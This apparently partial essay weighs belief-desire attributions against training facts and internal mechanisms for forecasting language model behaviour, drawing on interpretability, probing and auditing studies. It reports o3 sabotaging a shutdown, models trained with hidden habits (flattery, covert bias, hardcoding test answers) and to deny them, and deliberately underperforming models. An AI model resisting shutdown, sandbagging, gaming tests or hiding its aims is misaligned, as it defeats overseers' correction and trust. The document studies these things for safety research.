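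Experiments on newer models support the claim that a model works out an intermediate answer and then uses it, but they didn't test whether failures come from reaching one of these steps too late. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so a model can be right without taking both steps. The "spider" and "ant" swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 extend the evidence for an intermediate step to a much stronger model.

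### The missing seahorse

In September 2025, users of X noticed that ChatGPT responded erratically when asked whether there is a seahorse emoji. No such emoji exists, but the model would answer yes, print a fish or a horse, tell the user that this was wrong, and try again, sometimes many times. The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* reports that Claude and other models also answered that the emoji exists.

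The web page *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang. To print a token, a model has to build a final activation similar to that token's vector. For a seahorse emoji, it builds roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji". The last step multiplies this activation with every token's vector, and since no token matches, the model prints the closest one. The wrong emoji then becomes part of the model's input, so the model can detect that it isn't a seahorse.

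Suppose that vectors had only three numbers, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and that the model builds (1, 1, 1).

| Token | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| The word "horse" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

Without the top score, the fish and the horse tie for first place, and small differences in the context could determine which one wins on each attempt.

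If we say the model believes there is a seahorse emoji, we can correctly predict that it will say yes, but not that it will then produce the wrong emoji. A person with the same belief who couldn't find the emoji on her phone wouldn't send a horse, apologise and send a fish. The blog post quotes Theia Vogel, who investigated the episode, as suggesting that models may have picked up this belief from people, many of whom share it, or inferred it from the other sea animals that have emoji.

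Futurism, a news site, linked the behaviour to sycophancy and a willingness to bend the truth to satisfy the user, but a string of wrong emoji seems unlikely to satisfy anyone. That explanation also predicts the same loop for any missing emoji that a user seems to want, whereas Huang's predicts it only when the model treats the emoji as existing.

This mechanism is the least well tested of those here, because the evidence comes mainly from reading activations rather than changing them. To test it, a researcher could add a token with a matching vector to an open model and train the model to recognise it as a seahorse. If the missing token causes the loop, the model should print the new token and stop.

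Not every model had the problem. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, an informal test that appeared within days, recorded Kimi K2 correcting itself repeatedly before deciding that the emoji doesn't exist. In the same test, gpt-oss-20b looped in its written reasoning, while Sonoma Sky Alpha answered correctly. All three models lacked a token for the emoji, so the missing token alone can't explain the loop. A forecaster needs to know about the false belief to predict whether a model will try to produce the emoji, and about the mechanism to predict what happens when it tries. Another plausible but missing emoji would be a better test for models released since, because they may have been trained on discussions of this one.

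### Whether human illusions are a fair comparison

Defenders of belief talk can point out that people have illusions too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. We say that this person believes the lines are equal but sees them as unequal. People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 may tell a child, "I worked it out from 7 × 7." If we still credit people with beliefs despite such illusions and wrong accounts, we shouldn't stop crediting models with beliefs for the same reasons.

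This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that models have no beliefs. It helps a forecaster less, because even in people we predict the Müller-Lyer illusion from how vision works rather than from what they believe or want. How far she can rely on beliefs and desires depends on how often such exceptions come up and whether she can tell in advance when to expect one.

These studies don't show how common the failures are. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. Biran and colleagues deliberately collected failures, up to 50 for each type of intermediate answer, so their numbers don't give a failure rate either. To measure one, researchers would have to use beliefs and desires to predict a model's responses to a random sample of ordinary prompts, then count the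 wrong predictions.

Some of the failures occur where a sensible user of the intentional stance would already be careful. We don't expect a person to multiply 47 by 86 in a second, even if she knows how, and we can likewise expect less of a model that has to answer a two-step question without writing anything down. The seahorse emoji is like a key missing from a keyboard, so it is a case for the design stance.

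The Karpathy question contains no such warning. Asking for a paper by a well-known researcher is an ordinary request, and a forecaster who relies on Haiku's earlier honesty about Batson has no obvious reason to drop that assumption. Asking a model how it did a sum is just as ordinary. Belief and desire correctly predict the answer to the sum, 95, and only the model's account of its method is wrong. An interpretationist can discount that account, as she can Claude's promise of a blue blazer, but she must first have learned to do so.

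The circuit descriptions also use many mental terms. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku is "skeptical" of requests by default, engages in "motivated reasoning" about the cosine, and plans its rhymes. Ferrando and colleagues write about self-knowledge. If the forecasts depended on these terms, predicting from circuits would hardly be an alternative to predicting from beliefs and desires.

In most of these cases, we can replace the mental terms without losing the prediction. "Motivated reasoning" here means that the model calculates an intermediate number from the hint, which is enough to predict that a different hint will produce a different number. Ferrando and colleagues count a name as "known" if the model gets at least two facts about it right. But they needed the everyday distinction between known and unknown names to find the features, because they had to sort the names before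 comparing activations.

The labels can also mislead. Features called "known answer" were active for Karpathy although Haiku didn't know the answer, so anyone who took the label literally would have predicted that Haiku would name a real paper. The label "familiar name" would have been closer to what the experiments support.

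## Which kind of account predicts better on new cases

Nobody seems to have compared how well a model's beliefs and desires, its training, and its circuits each predict its answers to the same new prompts. The closest studies compare only some of these approaches or test them on related tasks, such as detecting wrong answers or finding a hidden habit.

### Spotting wrong answers from the inside

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing how a model solves a familiar task helps to predict when it will get an unfamiliar version wrong. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks:

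- deciding whether a price falls between two limits
- finishing sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the shop, Bob gave a book to"
- recalling facts
- answering multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects
- following an instruction to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter

The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or adding typos. They deliberately picked changes that made the model less accurate. On the sentences about names, rewording reduced its accuracy from 98 to 71 per cent.

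Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the model is still solving the task in its usual way. To finish the sentence about Alice and Bob, the model has to work out whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method then goes as follows:

1. Find the part of the activations that carries "first" or "second". Copying this part from one prompt to another should change which name the model picks.
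2. Collect prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "When Carol and Dan went to the park, Carol gave a ball to", where it said "Dan".
3. Give the model a new prompt, say the one about Alice and Bob with typos, and note its answer. Suppose it is "Alice", the first name.
4. Copy the part found in step 1 from the new prompt into each of the old ones. If the model reached "Alice" in its usual way, it should now pick the first name in the old prompts too, and say "Carol" instead of "Dan".

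The score is the share of the k old prompts in which this happens:

score = (number of old prompts that give the expected name) / k

A low score suggests that the model got to "Alice" by some other route, so its answer is less likely to be right.

*Value probing* uses the same part of the activations but takes less computation. A probe is used to predict "first" or "second" from it, and the score is the probability of the more likely of the two. If the probability of "first" is 0.98, the model is probably right, but at 0.55 the activation is close to the boundary between the two values and a mistake is more likely.

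Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer, and with ordinary probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured success by *AUC-ROC*, another name for the AUROC used for truth probes. Here it is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Only the order matters, so a method that gave every right answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49 would get a perfect 1.

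The price task shows what happened when the prompts changed:

| Method | Usual prompts | Different currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary probe on the prompt's last token | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Value probing | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The ordinary probe did best on dollar prices but was little better than guessing when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 altered versions of the tasks, and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. On the usual multiple-choice questions, however, it scored 0.785, while confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions about law and algebra share little except their format, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them.

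This is the best evidence so far that mechanisms help predict new cases. The parts that affected the model's answers were generally the ones that still predicted its mistakes after the prompts changed. But some early-layer activations were poor predictors even though copying them reliably changed the answers, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

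The study still falls short of the comparison we want between predictions from mental states and predictions from mechanisms. Its method requires someone to know roughly how the model solves a task beforehand. Counterfactual simulation also requires the model's answer, so it is used to assess an answer rather than predict one, and it doesn't show which wrong answer to expect.

Huang and colleagues did not test belief attribution either. The attribution "It knows how to compare prices and wants to be right" gives every question the same score, so its AUC-ROC would be 0.5. But a person who had watched the model for an hour might add that typos confuse it, and we don't know how accurate her predictions would be.

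### The disappointing record of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders could in principle remove the need to know the algorithm beforehand, because researchers can use them to find features without specifying which ones to look for. If those features match the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a probe that can use every number in an activation.

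Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse-autoencoder probes on 113 yes/no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had been on the front page. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and measured it on another. They did this first with only ordinary methods to choose from, then with the sparse-autoencoder probes added. The probes were picked for 14 tasks, and adding them made the average result on the second set slightly worse. They also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

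On eight tasks the researchers also changed the kind of input, for instance by translating sentences into another language. The sparse-autoencoder probes often performed worse than ordinary ones on the changed inputs. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, an account of the same project, the researchers repeatedly got promising results that disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

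In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similarly disappointing result. It trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on requests that used unfamiliar *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. An ordinary probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new requests (1 is perfect). Probes that used a handful of sparse-autoencoder features were almost perfect on familiar requests but did somewhat worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. After this and other negative results, the team moved much of its effort to other work.

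The autoencoders did help the team clean up its data. One feature that separated harmless requests from harmful ones turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found that simpler methods could catch such problems too.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought people were drawing the wrong lesson. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better probes, because these experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it can use only a few concepts. He preferred tests in which people use their understanding of the features to discard misleading ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this by having another model rank features by relevance and dropping the less relevant ones. This slightly improved the probes on two of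 three tasks.

A more basic problem for prediction is that most of these probes classify the text a model reads, not what the model does next. In the DeepMind experiment, a request kept the label "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied, so even a perfect probe wouldn't have shown whether the model would refuse.

Later work gives further reason to distrust the labels on features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four leading kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they reproduced the activations fairly well.

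The researchers then trained autoencoders on real models while holding some parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for editing a model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. So a successful edit is weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units. But a prediction about behaviour can be correct whatever the feature turns out to be, so Korznikov's result doesn't undermine Lindsey and colleagues' correct prediction of which of two written solutions would follow a user's hint.

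Some of these faults may be fixable. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a training method that noticeably improved the probes on eight sets of altered inputs, though probes on the raw activations still did better. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) proposes that current autoencoders generalise badly because they fail to recover the underlying concepts when a network packs many into few dimensions. *Sparse coding*, which searches for the best combination of directions separately for each activation, recovered them in the paper's small artificial example.

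### People and auditors

Most people predict a chatbot from its behaviour. They see it do one thing well and guess what else it can do, as they would with a colleague. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, but their guesses often didn't match what the models could do. When mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, presumably because its successes led them to trust it on too many others. The models tested are now old, so the study doesn't show whether people predict current ones better.

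Recent auditing exercises come closer to comparing forecasters with and without access to a model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. They then trained the models not to confess. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

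| What the investigator could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words another model chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last row involves access to the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues tried four other internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, and none did as well as the three best external ones. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had milder training against confessing. They hardly changed the rate on models that had learned from example conversations, and they slightly lowered it when the training against confessing was stronger.

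Tools for examining a model's internals could be useful in particular cases. With ordinary chat, the investigator discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government and so gave the investigator something to ask about. It succeeded 15 times when another model chose the openings of many replies.

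The best external tools partly recovered facts about training, so their success doesn't show that beliefs and desires predict better. When the investigator had the model that favours Anthropic write its own user messages, the model invented users who said they worked there. Those messages reflected its training examples and let the investigator find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, whereas none of the internal tools had helped.

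The results also depend on the investigator's skill. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected answers into its code, the autoencoder pointed to programming contests, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence. Naming a hidden habit is also easier than forecasting it. The description "It secretly wants users to become attached" would count as a success here, but Sheshadri and colleagues didn't measure how well it predicts the model's next reply.

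Two exercises with human teams support different conclusions. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers. Marks says that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders in that exercise, which supports the design stance. In the other, the teams had to find models that were deliberately underperforming, and talking to the models and studying their answers wasn't enough.

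### Why a model resisted shutdown

One well-known dispute shows how much people can learn about a model's aims without examining its internals. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, and many readers concluded that it wanted to survive.

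A second team, which specialises in looking inside models, built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model failed to comply, its written reasoning kept returning to the unfinished maths. The team suspected that Gemini wanted to finish and couldn't tell which instruction came first. To find out, it changed the instructions and counted how often the model asked for the next problem straight away, accepting the shutdown:

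| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

If Gemini had wanted to survive, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist more. If it only wanted to finish the maths, it should have complied once it had handed in its answers, even under the original instructions. It complied every time in that case. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini.

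The explanation that the model wants to survive did worse than the explanation that it wants to finish its task and is unsure which instruction matters more. Both belong to the intentional stance, and no one needed to examine the model's circuits to decide between them. One of Palisade's researchers agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

The better attribution, "unclear instructions", still doesn't let us predict which wording will be clear enough. Palisade tried its own clearer wording, which reduced resistance but did not end it.

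One critic also objected that the two explanations are closer than they look. Being switched off gets in the way of almost any task, so a model that thinks ahead has a reason to avoid it. On this view, Gemini may have followed that reasoning all along and given more weight to an explicit order. The critic expects that forbidding one such behaviour won't prevent others, while a member of the second team hopes that a general rule, such as never doing anything the developers would object to, could cover them all. Someone could test this by giving a model the general rule and then cutting off a tool it needs, which the instructions don't mention. If the model accepted shutdowns but resisted losing the tool, the critic's account would have predicted better.

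### What each kind of forecast costs

A forecaster who has to choose a method today faces roughly these trade-offs:

| | Beliefs and desires | Training and text encoding | Internal mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few conversations | Facts about data and tokens, which companies often keep private | Access to the network, and usually a mechanism that somebody has already worked out |
| Scope | Almost any request | Tasks where we can tell what was common or rare in training | The few tasks that researchers have studied closely |
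| Precision | Often which option, seldom which mistake | Which kinds of question will go wrong | Sometimes the exact word or number |
| How far ahead | A whole conversation or task | Until the developer retrains the model | Mostly the next answer, or a line of verse |

The last column has exceptions. Researchers can use persona vectors to forecast how training will change a model's character, which is looking much further ahead than a single answer. But in the maze experiments, decoders were far worse at predicting five moves than one.

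Mechanistic methods also differ widely in how much computation they need. For an answer of 10 tokens, measuring the model's confidence takes 10 runs through the network. Counterfactual simulation with 20 old prompts takes about 200, while value probing takes around 5. A company might accept the extra computation for medical records but not for every chat message.

Predicting a language model's behaviour from beliefs and desires takes far less effort and covers far more cases than predicting it from mechanisms, so a mechanistic prediction is worth making only if it is much more accurate on the cases it covers. A direct comparison would have to measure whether it is more accurate, and on how many ordinary cases.

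### A head-to-head test

Suppose an open model handles complaints for an online shop by refunding the customer, sending a replacement, refusing, or passing the case to a person. Three teams get six weeks and the same 2,000 practice complaints with the model's decisions. The first team can also talk to the model, and describes its behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. The second also gets the training data and the token vocabulary. The third also gets the weights and can intervene on activations. A fourth team gets everything the others have.

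The teams would then forecast the model's decisions on 1,000 new complaints, giving a probability to each of the four options before anyone sees the results. The complaints should be a random sample, so that nobody can choose the cases that suit a favourite method. A quarter would stay as customers wrote them. The organisers would alter the rest in one of three ways:

- *Form.* They add typos, change the currency or translate the complaint. Training and text encoding ought to help most here.
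- *Information and incentives.* A receipt contradicts the customer, or the shop says that it will review every refund. These changes give beliefs and desires the best chance.
- *Length.* The customer argues for twenty messages before the model decides.

The third team's access to the model has to be limited, because anyone with the weights could run the model on each new complaint and read off its decision, winning the contest without explaining anything. In the first round, every team would therefore work only from the text of the complaints, without running the model on them. In the second round, the third and fourth teams would also get activations from the first half of the network's layers, recorded before the model writes a word.

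Each team would have to beat some simple forecasts:

- how often the model usually picks each option
- its decision on the most similar practice complaint
- the model's own guess when someone asks what it would do in such a case
- a forecast by another language model that has read the practice decisions but has no theory about them
- in the second round, an ordinary probe on the same activations

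There should also be a check on the first team, in which some members unknowingly receive a description of a different model's beliefs and desires instead. If they forecast as well as their teammates, the description of the right model added nothing to the team's general sense of how chatbots behave.

The organisers would score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the model did. A simpler version with 100 complaints shows how scope and precision would trade off. The teams forecast only whether the model follows the shop's policy, which it does in 80 cases.

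The first team makes a prediction for every complaint. It gives 75 of them a 93 per cent chance of being handled correctly, and 70 of those are. It gives the other 25 a 40 per cent chance, and 10 are. The third team understands the mechanism behind the model's responses to only some complaints. For those, it gives a 95 per cent chance to the outcome that occurs. For the rest, it uses the usual rate of correct handling, 80 per cent. In this example, the model breaks the policy on a quarter of the complaints the third team understands.

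| Forecast | Average log score |
|---|---|
| The usual rate for every complaint | −0.50 |
| Beliefs and desires | −0.35 |
| Mechanism, understood for 40 complaints | −0.29 |
| Mechanism, understood for 20 complaints | −0.40 |

A score closer to zero is better, so the third team wins if it understands 40 of the complaints and loses if it understands only 20, even though it is equally accurate about those it understands in both cases. We can learn a fair amount from published circuit studies about accuracy on chosen examples, but almost nothing about how many new cases a team would understand. The organisers should therefore report each team's score along with the number of complaints for which it made a specific forecast.

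The fourth team's results may matter most to whoever deploys the model. If that team does no better than the first, the shop can predict its assistant's behavior by talking to it and save the cost of the other methods. If the fourth team does better only on the altered complaints, the shop would know when to pay to examine the model's internals.
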